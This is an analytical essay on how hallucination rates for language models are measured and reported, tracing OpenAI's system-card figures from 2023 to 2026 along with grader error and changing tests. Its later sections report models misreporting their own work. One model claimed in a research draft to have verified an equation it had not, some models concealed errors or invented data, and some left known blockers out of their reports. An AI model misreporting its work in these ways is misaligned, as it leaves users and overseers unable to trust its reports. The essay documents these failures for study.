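The error rate on attempted questions can fall, and be reported as a fall in hallucinations, without the model learning anything. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a small open model with five published methods meant to make models more factual. One method, FLAME, cut the model's error rate on attempted SimpleQA questions from 82% to about 79% because the model abstained on 85% of questions, up from 81%. It still answered only about 3% of all questions correctly.

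The error rate on questions not answered correctly is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions. When o4-mini lacked the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. Its successor did so a third of the time. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses the same denominator in its hallucination test. The measure separates a habit of guessing from a lack of knowledge, which helps developers train models to guess less, but it can mislead customers. For example, a model that gets 95% of questions right, gets 4% wrong and abstains on 1% would have a rate of 80%. A model that gets 20% right, gets 40% wrong and abstains on 40% would have a lower rate, 50%, despite giving ten times as many wrong answers.

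The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. Wei and colleagues describe a general version, C − kW, in which the tester picks the penalty k and guessing helps only when the model's confidence is above k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of nine, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −212 and o4-mini −651. No penalty is correct for every use, because a wrong answer does little harm in a pub quiz but a wrong drug dose could do far more harm than nine right ones do good.

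The SimpleQA paper also uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The F-score is 30% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in this score, which they credit Kalai with pointing out. A model can raise its F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. A model with an F-score of 30% therefore gains from a guess with a 16% chance of being right, so the score rewards answers that are very likely to be false.

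All of these formulas depend on how the grader classifies hedged replies. In one SimpleQA-style question, the model must name the Dutch player who scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. Under the grader's instructions, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect, because the hedge doesn't cancel the contradiction. This rule sensibly stops models from getting credit by listing several names, but it also means that W includes some openly uncertain guesses, which are not strictly hallucinations.

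A developer that publishes C, W and A lets readers work out every measure in the table.

### Claims or whole replies

A biography that makes 30 claims can be mostly right, so it can't be graded simply as correct, wrong or abstained. The developer can instead report the share of claims that are false (the claim-level rate) or the share of replies with at least one false claim (the response-level rate).

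There are two ways to calculate a claim-level rate. Min and colleagues calculated the share of supported facts in each biography and then averaged those shares. The other way is to pool the claims from all the replies and calculate a single rate. If one reply has 2 claims, one of them false, and another has 38 claims, all true, the average error rate is 25% and the pooled rate is 2.5%. The pooled rate is lower here because pooling weights each reply by its number of claims instead of equally.

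Replies that contain no claims also need a scoring rule. Min and colleagues left out replies in which the model abstained, while Amatya and colleagues gave replies without claims a score of zero. One of the methods Amatya and colleagues tested had trained the model to answer in a word or so. Its share of supported claims on general questions was 10%, which rose to 78% when they left out the replies without claims.

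Neither version penalises a model for saying very little. To correct for this, researchers who use LongFact often report a score called F1@K, where K is the number of true claims they decide a good answer should contain. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If a reply makes 20 claims and 15 are true, its precision is 75%. With K set at 20, its recall is also 15 out of 20, so it scores 75%. With K at 100, recall drops to 15% and the same reply scores 25%. The choice of K is largely a matter of taste, so an F1@K score is hard to interpret unless the developer states K.

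The response-level rate grows with length. If each of n claims has the same chance p of being false, and the errors are independent, all of them are true with probability (1−p)^n. The chance of at least one false claim is

1 − (1−p)^n

At an error rate of 2% per claim, a reply with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. With 50 claims, the chance is 64%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, published in April 2026, shows that the error rate per claim and the error rate per reply can change by very different amounts. On user-flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, while its replies contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per reply.

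The more natural reading of the first figure is that the share of claims that were false was 23% lower for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. Read literally, the figure would require at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims to have been false, since no model can be more than 100% correct. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a drop in that share could produce the second figure. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per reply and 2% were false. The formula gives an error in 18.3% of replies. If GPT-5.5 has a claim-level rate of 1.54%, which is 23% lower, and makes 12.6 claims per reply, the formula gives 17.8%, a fall of only 3%. If its replies had stayed at 10 claims, the formula would have given 14.4%, a fall of 21%.

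The number of false claims per reply barely changes in this example either, from 0.20 to 0.19. Whether users are better off depends on the additional claims. If these are things users wanted to know, the new model gives them more information with about the same number of mistakes. If they are padding, users have more to read and almost as many errors to find.

Errors in real replies are not independent. A model that mistakes one person for another will get several facts wrong, and Min and colleagues suggest that early errors lead to later ones. This clustering concentrates false claims in fewer replies, so the formula will overestimate the response-level rate. A chart in the GPT-5 card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, allows a rough comparison. The larger reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made about 7.5 claims per reply, of which 4.5% were false. The formula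 predicts an error in 29% of replies, but OpenAI reported 4.8%. Clustering explains only part of the gap, because OpenAI counted minor and major errors in the claim-level rate but only major ones in the response-level rate. A reader who misses this difference could conclude that false claims almost never occur alone or in small numbers.

A claim-level rate suits someone who will pick facts out of a long response, while a response-level rate suits someone who will forward the whole response to a client. Padding with safe, obvious statements lowers the claim-level rate, and longer responses raise the response-level rate, so developers should report the number of claims per response with either rate.

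Both rates also treat every claim as equally important. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split 170 model replies to questions about rumours on Japanese social media into 1,913 claims, only a quarter of which directly answered the question. Asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, the model falsely replied that there is normally a fee, then correctly added that the number to call is 119. Those two claims give an error rate of 50%. Adding ten accurate details about the ambulance service would lower it to 8%, though the answer to the question would still be wrong. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long replies they tested.

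### How a grader checks a long reply

For SimpleQA, the grader only has to compare each reply with a known correct answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the AI grader on two. A long reply has no answer key, so the grader must identify the claims and check whether they are true.

The GPT-5 card describes OpenAI's procedure for LongFact and FActScore prompts. OpenAI's o3 model first reads the prompt and the reply and lists the factual claims relevant to the question. It writes each claim as a sentence that makes sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns. It leaves out anything imaginative and lists repeated claims only once. In OpenAI's example, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017.

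OpenAI then sends the claims, in batches of ten, to separate runs of o3 with web access, along with the original prompt and reply. The model may search up to three times per claim. It marks each claim true, false or unsure and supplies links and excerpts as evidence. If the first step distorted a claim, so that the evidence contradicts the listed version but not the original reply, OpenAI instructs the model not to count it as an error. OpenAI then reports the claim-level error rate.

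The hallucination rate depends partly on how the grader divides a response into claims. If the model had got the dates of Obama's presidency wrong, one claim in six would be false, but a grader that treated each of the two sentences as a single claim would find an error in one of two. OpenAI also doesn't explain in the card how it counts claims marked "unsure". Suppose that out of 100 claims, 85 are true, 5 are false and 10 are unsure. The error rate is 5% if the unsure claims count as correct, 5.6% if OpenAI drops them and 15% if they count as errors. Obscure subjects, on which models hallucinate most, will produce more unsure claims.

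In this test, o3 graded its own replies as well as those of the GPT-5 models. If it tends to accept its own mistakes, that would have made o3 look better and GPT-5's advantage smaller, so the arrangement probably didn't favor GPT-5. OpenAI published both sets of instructions in full, so anyone with a similar model can repeat the procedure.

### What 75% agreement means

For its separate test on user traffic, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to find major and minor errors. To check the grader, humans independently assessed the claims it had extracted, and agreed with it on whether they were factual 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements, found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the humans did, and took this as a reason to trust the grader.

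That may well be right, since a person with limited time can easily miss a wrong date. But the grader and the humans disagreed on 25% of claims, which is more than any of the claim-level rates OpenAI reported for this test (4.5% to 12.9%).

OpenAI didn't state how many claims it checked or how it chose them, but the sample most likely contained an unusually large share of suspected errors. If the claims had resembled ordinary traffic, the grader would have called at most about 13% of them false. Even if the humans had rejected every one of those verdicts, that would account for only about half of the disagreements. The rest would have to be claims that the humans called false and the grader accepted, which fits poorly with the finding that the grader catches more errors than people do. Testing a grader on suspected errors is reasonable, but if OpenAI did this, the 75% agreement rate doesn't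 describe how the grader performs on ordinary conversations.

The check also covers only the claims that the grader extracted, so the humans never saw any false statement it left out.

An agreement rate of 75% is not unusual for this kind of work. Two researchers on Amatya's team independently labelled the same 300 claims and agreed on 78%. Their automatic grader matched their final labels on 84%. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports grader accuracy of 92% on short answers and 94% on long ones, in a check of about 500 facts. These figures come from different questions and definitions of support, so they don't show which grader is better, but they suggest that an error rate of several percent is normal for graders. The best models now have hallucination rates of about that size.

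### When the grader is wrong

A single agreement figure hides two kinds of mistake. A grader can miss a false claim, or it can flag a true one. Let r be the true error rate, s the share of false claims that the grader catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The rate it reports will be, on average,

R = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose the grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 30% of a model's claims are false, the reported rate is 27.5%, which is slightly too low. If only 5% are false, the reported rate is 8.75%, which is much too high. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when 20% of claims are false. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect graders generally make bad models look better than they are and good models look worse.

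As hallucinations become rarer, false alarms matter more. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a paper on content moderation, reports that false alarms cause most of the error in the measured rate when the thing being counted is rare. With the same grader, a model that halves its true error rate from 2% to 1% would see its reported rate fall only from 6.5% to 5.75%. Most of that 5.75% would be false alarms, so further improvement in the model would barely change the reported rate.

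A grader that misses most errors makes the reported rate too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges checking agents that handle customer transactions, warns about very low rates. If a grader catches a fifth of the defects and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. In one case the judge reported no defects, and the paper concludes that such a result puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people check some of the cases themselves. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing numbers of factual errors in open-ended answers, and found that scores from AI judges tracked the errors less reliably than scores from some more explicit methods.

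Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

r = (R − f) ÷ (s − f)

To use it, a developer needs estimates of s and f, which it can get by having people label a sample of the claims the grader judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled cases are enough to narrow the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points. That is far too wide for a rate of 5%, so a developer would need many more cases, including many true claims to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on human checking. At that price, 2,000 claims would cost $15,000, which is not much for a company that trains frontier models. Uncertainty about the grader adds to the chance variation in test results that comes from sampling questions.

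The correction assumes that people can settle what is true, but their answer depends on where they look. Amatya and colleagues' grader treated a claim as unsupported if a web search found nothing in its favour, so a true claim that the search missed counted the same as a false one. When the two human labellers agreed, the grader was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. At those rates, if a grader rejected 60 claims out of 100, only about 40 of the 100 would be unsupported. Checking the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points and changed the ranking of the methods.

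Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves if the grader makes the same mistakes on both models. Its errors then shrink the gap but leave the order unchanged. The grader may not make the same mistakes when the models write differently. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as fact-checkers, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, so replies from a model that pads its answers are easier to grade than replies from one that answers directly.

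Running the same grader twice can also change the result. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the replies. Regrading with a different AI model changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, mentioned this kind of variation as one reason scores shift in the days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in the same article that the GPT-6 Astra card gives "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a difference of two percentage points reflects hundreds of replies or a handful.

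## OpenAI's hallucination figures from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has reported on hallucinations for most of its main models since GPT-4, but it has changed the test three times. It started with internal tests of factual accuracy, then moved to two quizzes of short questions. It later tested models on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and then on conversations in which users had reported an error. Readers can usually compare a model with the one before it, but because no test covers the whole period, they can't work out from the system cards how much less often ChatGPT is wrong now than in 2023.

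The table below gives the main results. The o1 figures come from OpenAI's o3 card, and the GPT-5.1 figures come from its GPT-5.2 card. OpenAI presented the GPT-5.2 results in charts, and the table uses the values reported by Aigazine, an AI news site. The percentages for GPT-5.5 Instant are OpenAI's, as recorded in Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of published claims. These second-hand figures are less certain than the others. For the two quizzes, the table lists OpenAI's "hallucination rate" as a wrong-answer rate.

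| Date | Model | Test | Metric | Figure | Kept for the next model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Internal factual tests | Score for avoiding open-domain hallucinations | 19 points above its predecessor | No |
| December 2024 | o1 | PersonQA; SimpleQA | Wrong-answer rate | 16%; 44% | PersonQA |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | PersonQA | Wrong-answer rate | 19% | Yes |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | PersonQA; SimpleQA | Wrong-answer rate | 33% and 48%; 51% and 79% | SimpleQA only |
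| August 2025 | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | Ordinary conversations, search on | False claims; replies with a major error | 4.5%; 4.8% | Yes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | SimpleQA | Wrong-answer rate | 40% | Not for GPT-5.2 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Ordinary conversations | False claims; replies with a major error | 1.5%; 8.8% | Yes |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Ordinary conversations | False claims; replies with a major error | 0.8%; 5.8% | Not for GPT-5.5 |
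| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged conversations | False claims; replies with an error | Baseline for GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged conversations | False claims; replies with an error | Claims 23% more likely to be correct and errors in 3% fewer replies than GPT-5.4 | Yes |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Factuality-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes prompts | False claims; replies with an error | 37.3% fewer false claims (user-flagged) and 52.5% fewer (high-stakes) than GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged only |
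| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged conversations | Replies with any error; replies repeating the flagged error | "Slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5; flagged error repeated "significantly less often" | Yes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | User-flagged conversations | Replies with any error; replies repeating the flagged error | "Substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, for GPT-6.1 Terra |
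| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Tests of how it reports blocked work | Failure to mention an obstacle | More frequent than for GPT-6 Astra in two tests | Most recent model |

### The two quizzes and the Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI reported the GPT-4 result as the difference between two scores, without giving the scores. It began publishing hallucination rates with SimpleQA and PersonQA, and outsiders also had access to the SimpleQA questions. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had published PersonQA figures for o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and the test was close to being a regular measure.

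On 14 May 2025, four weeks after releasing o3, OpenAI opened a web page called the *Safety evaluations hub*, where visitors could pick a test and compare several models on it. OpenAI explained that system cards describe a model at launch, whereas the hub would let it share results "on an ongoing basis", and promised to update the page periodically. The hub covered four subjects: disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), hallucinations, and whether a model follows its operator's instructions when they conflict with a user's.

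For hallucinations, the hub reported accuracy and a hallucination rate on SimpleQA and PersonQA, both run without web browsing. OpenAI described the results as a subset of its tests and advised people to read them alongside the system cards. The hub also reused the o3 card's loose definition of the rate, "how often the model hallucinated", which doesn't specify the denominator.

A copy of the hub page stored at another web address in February 2026 still gives 14 May 2025 as the date of the last update. OpenAI may have made changes to the live page that the copy does not show. If the copy is accurate, OpenAI did not update the hub for nine months, during which it released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

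OpenAI now publishes its system cards on a different site with a similar name, the Deployment Safety Hub, and its announcement of the GPT-5.2 card sends readers there. This site seems to have replaced the old hub in practice. It has cards up to GPT-6.2, some with change logs, which the o3 card lacked. The old hub let readers compare models on the same test, whereas a system card compares one model with a few predecessors on whichever tests OpenAI is using at the time. A reader who wants a longer series has to assemble it from several cards and check whether the tests match.

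GPT-5's card, published that August, soon after the hub opened, has no PersonQA result and no explanation for its absence. On the hub, OpenAI had said it would regularly update its tests because older ones become saturated, meaning they stop showing meaningful differences as models improve. Saturation is a good reason to retire a test, but PersonQA did not seem saturated, since o3 had just answered a third of its questions wrongly. Readers who had learned from the news that o3 often made things up about people could not tell from GPT-5's card whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

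### GPT-5 and ordinary conversations

In the hallucination section of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gave the most prominence to a new test that used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The model could search the web, and OpenAI published the results in a chart labeled with percentages. The card also included SimpleQA results, so readers could, unusually, see how four models did on both kinds of test.

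| Model | False claims, ordinary conversations | Replies with a major error, ordinary conversations | Wrong-answer rate, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |

The model in the first row has the best figures, but most ChatGPT users would have got answers from the one in the third. GPT-5 was a system of several models with a router that chose between them, and OpenAI described the faster one, gpt-5-main, as the model that "answers most questions". About one in nine of its replies contained a major error, compared with one in 21 from gpt-5-thinking. That was still a large improvement on GPT-4o, the model it replaced, which made a major error in about one in five replies.

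The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made false claims 65% less often in ordinary conversations, but its wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA was only six percentage points lower, which OpenAI called a slight improvement. Search explains some of this difference, since the models could use it in the conversations but not on SimpleQA. It can't explain all of it, because gpt-5-thinking also made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on biographies and other long answers with search turned off.

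The difference may lie in how much freedom the question gives the model. A model writing a biography chooses which facts to include, and it can omit the ones it is unsure of without the reader noticing. A SimpleQA question calls for one particular fact, so the model has to supply it or admit that it can't, and gpt-5-thinking abstained only about 5% of the time. If this explanation is right, GPT-5 had become much better at choosing what to mention but only slightly better at admitting ignorance when asked directly. A developer building a reference tool would want to know how well a model does the latter, but would learn little about it from a year of later cards, because OpenAI left SimpleQA out of GPT-5.2's card and the main cards that followed.

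The new rate was therefore closer to ordinary use, but readers couldn't check it as they could the SimpleQA rate. OpenAI can't just release the conversations, since they belong to its users, but it could have kept publishing SimpleQA results alongside the new test with little extra effort.

### Below one per cent

OpenAI used the same test on ordinary conversations for GPT-5.2. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the new model as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. Aigazine described the same results as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

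Both descriptions are defensible. By Aigazine's figures, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were false, 1.5% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's and 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. The fall from GPT-5.1 is nearly half, but more than half of that fall only made up for ground lost since GPT-5. In absolute terms, GPT-5.2 made three fewer false claims per thousand than GPT-5. OpenAI chose the more modest description of its own results, which counts in its favour. (GPT-5's rates in this chart also differ from the ones OpenAI had published in August.)

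OpenAI broke the results down by subject for the first time in this series. It used an AI classifier to pick out conversations about business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. OpenAI reported a hallucination rate below 1% in all five when browsing was on. Rates by subject are more useful to an accountant or a lawyer than an average over everything people ask ChatGPT.

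A rate below 1% is also easy to misread because it is a share of claims, not replies. According to Aigazine, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies in the same test had at least one major error.

### Conversations that users flagged

For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI based its main hallucination figure on conversations that users had flagged, instead of the ordinary conversations it had used earlier. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on cases where errors were harming the user experience.

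OpenAI gave a fuller reason in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for the model that had become ChatGPT's default. The card uses three sets of prompts: factuality-heavy conversations, user-flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI explained that it made the tests hard to provide "a sensitive research signal over time", not to measure how often ChatGPT is wrong for the average user.

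There is a statistical case for this. Suppose two models make errors in shares p₁ and p₂ of their replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a tester who draws separate samples needs roughly this many replies from each model:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Aigazine reported that 7.3% of GPT-5's replies and 5.8% of GPT-5.2's contained errors. Telling these rates apart takes about 4,300 replies from each model. If harder prompts raised the rates to 50% and 40%, a similar relative gap, about 380 replies from each would be enough.

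That saves effort for researchers who test many versions of a model during training. It is a weaker reason to leave the ordinary rate out of a system card, because an AI grader can check 4,300 replies and OpenAI has plenty of conversations. The better reason is that a grader's false alarms distort the rate less on hard prompts, where the replies contain more real errors.

Readers lose the only figure that came close to showing how often ChatGPT is wrong. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on flagged conversations "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production". The warning is clear and well placed, but OpenAI gives no production rate in the hallucination section.

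### From percentages to adverbs

OpenAI also changed how it words the results. The o3 card gives percentages in a table. For GPT-5, the text gives relative improvements, such as "65% smaller", and the rates are in a chart and a table. The text for GPT-5.5 has two relative figures, and the text for GPT-5.6 has none. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together, as making "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5, with the values in a chart. The final card uses the same wording. For GPT-6 Astra, the wording is "substantially fewer".

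A relative figure omits the starting rate. GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant did, which could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. A doctor might reasonably refuse to use a model with a 9.5% rate but accept one with a 0.95% rate. Adverbs also omit the size of the change, so a reader can't tell from the text whether "substantially fewer" is a bigger improvement than 37.3% fewer. People who search or quote a card will mostly find the text.

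Some of this is understandable, because by mid-2026 OpenAI was testing models at several levels of reasoning effort (the amount of work a model does before it replies) and plotting a curve instead of giving one score. A single percentage would have hidden the variation between levels. OpenAI noted that GPT-6 Astra's improvements on flagged conversations were largest at very low settings, so a user who always chooses the highest setting should expect a smaller gain. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest setting it uses in the product, because that setting accounts for the vast majority of use. A card could still state the rate at that setting in a sentence and show the rest in a chart.

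OpenAI also changed which errors it counts. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, it counted replies with at least one major error. From GPT-5.5 on, it has counted replies with any factual error, which will give a higher rate for the same replies. With GPT-5.6, it replaced the claim-level rate with a measure of how often the model repeats the error that the user had flagged.

When OpenAI dropped the claim-level hallucination rate, it kept the measure on which GPT-5.5 had looked worse. GPT-5.5 had improved far more per claim than per reply because it made more claims in each reply. Without the claim-level rate, readers can't tell whether a model has become less accurate or is making more claims per reply.

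The new measure works like a regression test in software, which checks that an old bug hasn't come back. It can also help show when new errors have replaced old ones, which the overall rate alone can't. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the flagged errors "significantly less often" than GPT-5.5, but made only "slightly fewer" errors overall. If "significantly" means by a lot rather than statistically detectable, many of the replies that avoided the old mistake must have contained a different one, which the user who flagged the original might not notice.

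OpenAI has at least kept this test for several releases in a row. It appears in the contents lists of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Ordinary traffic in the alignment chapter

OpenAI took ordinary conversations out of the hallucination section of its system cards, but it still uses them elsewhere in the same cards, in what it calls deployment simulation. It takes past conversations with the current model, has the new model regenerate the last reply, and labels the new replies automatically. It uses the results to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release.

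The method can detect very rare events. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's conversation turns would break its harassment policy. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the estimates with what actually happened. The estimates for misaligned behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is too imprecise to distinguish 0.8% from 1.1% but precise enough for a customer to tell whether the error rate is nearer to 1% or 10%.

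OpenAI checks these simulations for fabricated facts, among other behaviours. It counts fabrication as a form of deception, in which a model's reply misrepresents its own reasoning or actions, so the category is narrower than hallucination and excludes honest mistakes such as getting a date wrong. It is still the closest measure in the 2026 cards to a hallucination rate on ordinary traffic, and its trend is the opposite of the one in the flagged conversations. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that fabricated facts seemed to have increased. For GPT-5.6, it reported less concealed uncertainty and fewer false reports of finished work, but implied that fabricated facts had increased again.

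OpenAI doubted both results. It suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had produced false alarms for GPT-5.5, perhaps because a reply can look invented once the details behind it are gone. For GPT-5.6, it noted that the overall rate was very low and that the AI judge for this category was known to be less precise. These reasons are plausible, and two noisy results don't establish that ChatGPT got worse. But the flagged conversations showed only a 3% improvement for GPT-5.5 and a "slight" one for GPT-5.6. The published evidence gave customers little reason to think that either release made ordinary answers more reliable.

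### Missing images and blocked work

OpenAI also classifies as deception some invented answers that other developers would count as hallucinations. One test removes the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and checks whether the model answers anyway. In GPT-5's system card, o3 did so 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%.

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI split its missing-image test by how strictly the prompt fixed the answer's format, for example by asking for only an integer. On the strict prompts, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave deceptive answers 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to the model putting the format ahead of admitting that it couldn't see an image. That accounts for only part of the change, because the rate on the lenient prompts also rose, from 34.1% to 54%.

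The same card reports a hallucination rate under 1% in five professional fields and a rate of 88.8% for describing charts that aren't there. The rates differ because the first covers ordinary questions with search on, while the second comes from a test designed to provoke the error. In ordinary traffic, deception of all kinds fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. But the 88.8% figure, which appears outside the section headed "Hallucinations", is more relevant to a company that wants a model to read thousands of scanned invoices, because some of them will fail to upload.

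The section on deceiving users in GPT-6 Astra's card doesn't include the test. It has one test on coding and another in which the model's search tool doesn't work. OpenAI reported that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed four times as often as Astra on the first and ten times as often on the second, and it showed the rates themselves in charts.

OpenAI has begun to publish individual cases as well as rates. The GPT-5.6 card describes how the model edited an internal research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, when it had done neither. When challenged, the model found that the script had simply been given the expected answer. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described six incidents in which models had concealed errors or invented data, and explained how it plans to report later ones. A case like the equation shows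 a research manager what to look for in a way that a percentage can't, but six cases don't show how common the problem is.

The card for the latest release, GPT-6.2 in November, continues the shift in emphasis away from factual errors. GPT-5's card listed reducing hallucinations first among OpenAI's advances. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), lists the new card's seven safety highlights, and none concerns factual accuracy. One concerns honesty. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

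OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Companies that use the models without those instructions should presumably expect more of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on a test called Blocker Deception, which was already in the October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so readers may be able to follow this failure from one release to the next.

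A hallucination rate would miss an omission. For example, a model might report that it has updated the quarterly sales figures from the regional files without mentioning that one region's file was missing. Every statement in the report may be true, which would make its claim-level error rate zero, but the sales total would still be wrong.

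## Keeping a rate comparable over time and correcting it

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 51% for o3 on SimpleQA in the model's April 2025 card. Four months later, in the GPT-5 card, it reported 46% for the same model on the same test. The reported rate for o4-mini also fell, from 79% to 75%.

Chance is unlikely to explain a five-point gap, because with more than 4,000 questions, random variation would rarely separate two runs by more than about two points. OpenAI noted in both cards that its figures for older models come from their latest versions, so it may have tested a newer o3. A new grader, prompt or reasoning setting could also have produced the gap, and OpenAI doesn't identify the cause in either card.

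The choice of o3 figure affects how much GPT-5 appears to improve. The new model, gpt-5-thinking, had a hallucination rate of 40%, which is 6 points lower than o3's August figure and 11 points lower than its April one. OpenAI used the August figure, which showed the smaller improvement. A reader who took each model's rate from its launch card would get the 11-point improvement instead.

### What breaks a series

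Developers often replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares two versions of GPT-5 that it labels by date, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3. The hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. Without the dates, readers would see two rates for GPT-5 and couldn't tell that the model had changed. A name can also cover two versions at once. OpenAI tested the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it offers to programmers, and noted that the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different.

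The reasoning setting can change a score as much as a new model does. OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that, with web search, 6.1% of GPT-5.2's replies contained errors, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1, a 30% reduction. Without search, the rates were nearly the same, at 12.0% and 12.7%. GPT-5.2 ran at a new setting called "xhigh", while GPT-5.1 ran at "high", its highest. That is a fair comparison of the best each product can do, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more computing.

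The system card OpenAI published the same day gives slightly different figures for GPT-5.2, 5.8% with search and 10.9% without, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article. Both documents give 12.7% for GPT-5.1 without search, so OpenAI probably ran only the new model twice, or at two settings. A customer comparing the two documents can't tell which GPT-5.2 figure to use.

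Improving the grader also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI found that an image safety test had marked some acceptable replies as failures, and said it would fix the grader later. Fixing it is right, but the next model's score will rise even if its behaviour stays the same.

Questions that leak into training data have a similar effect. SimpleQA's questions and answers have been public since 2024, so a model trained since then may have memorised some of them without becoming more reliable on anything else. OpenAI had the same concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scores 100% on the original test and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 78.5%. On a version built from flaws of the previous three months, the scores are 39% and 5.5%. The recent flaws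 may also be harder to exploit, so leakage probably explains only part of the drop.

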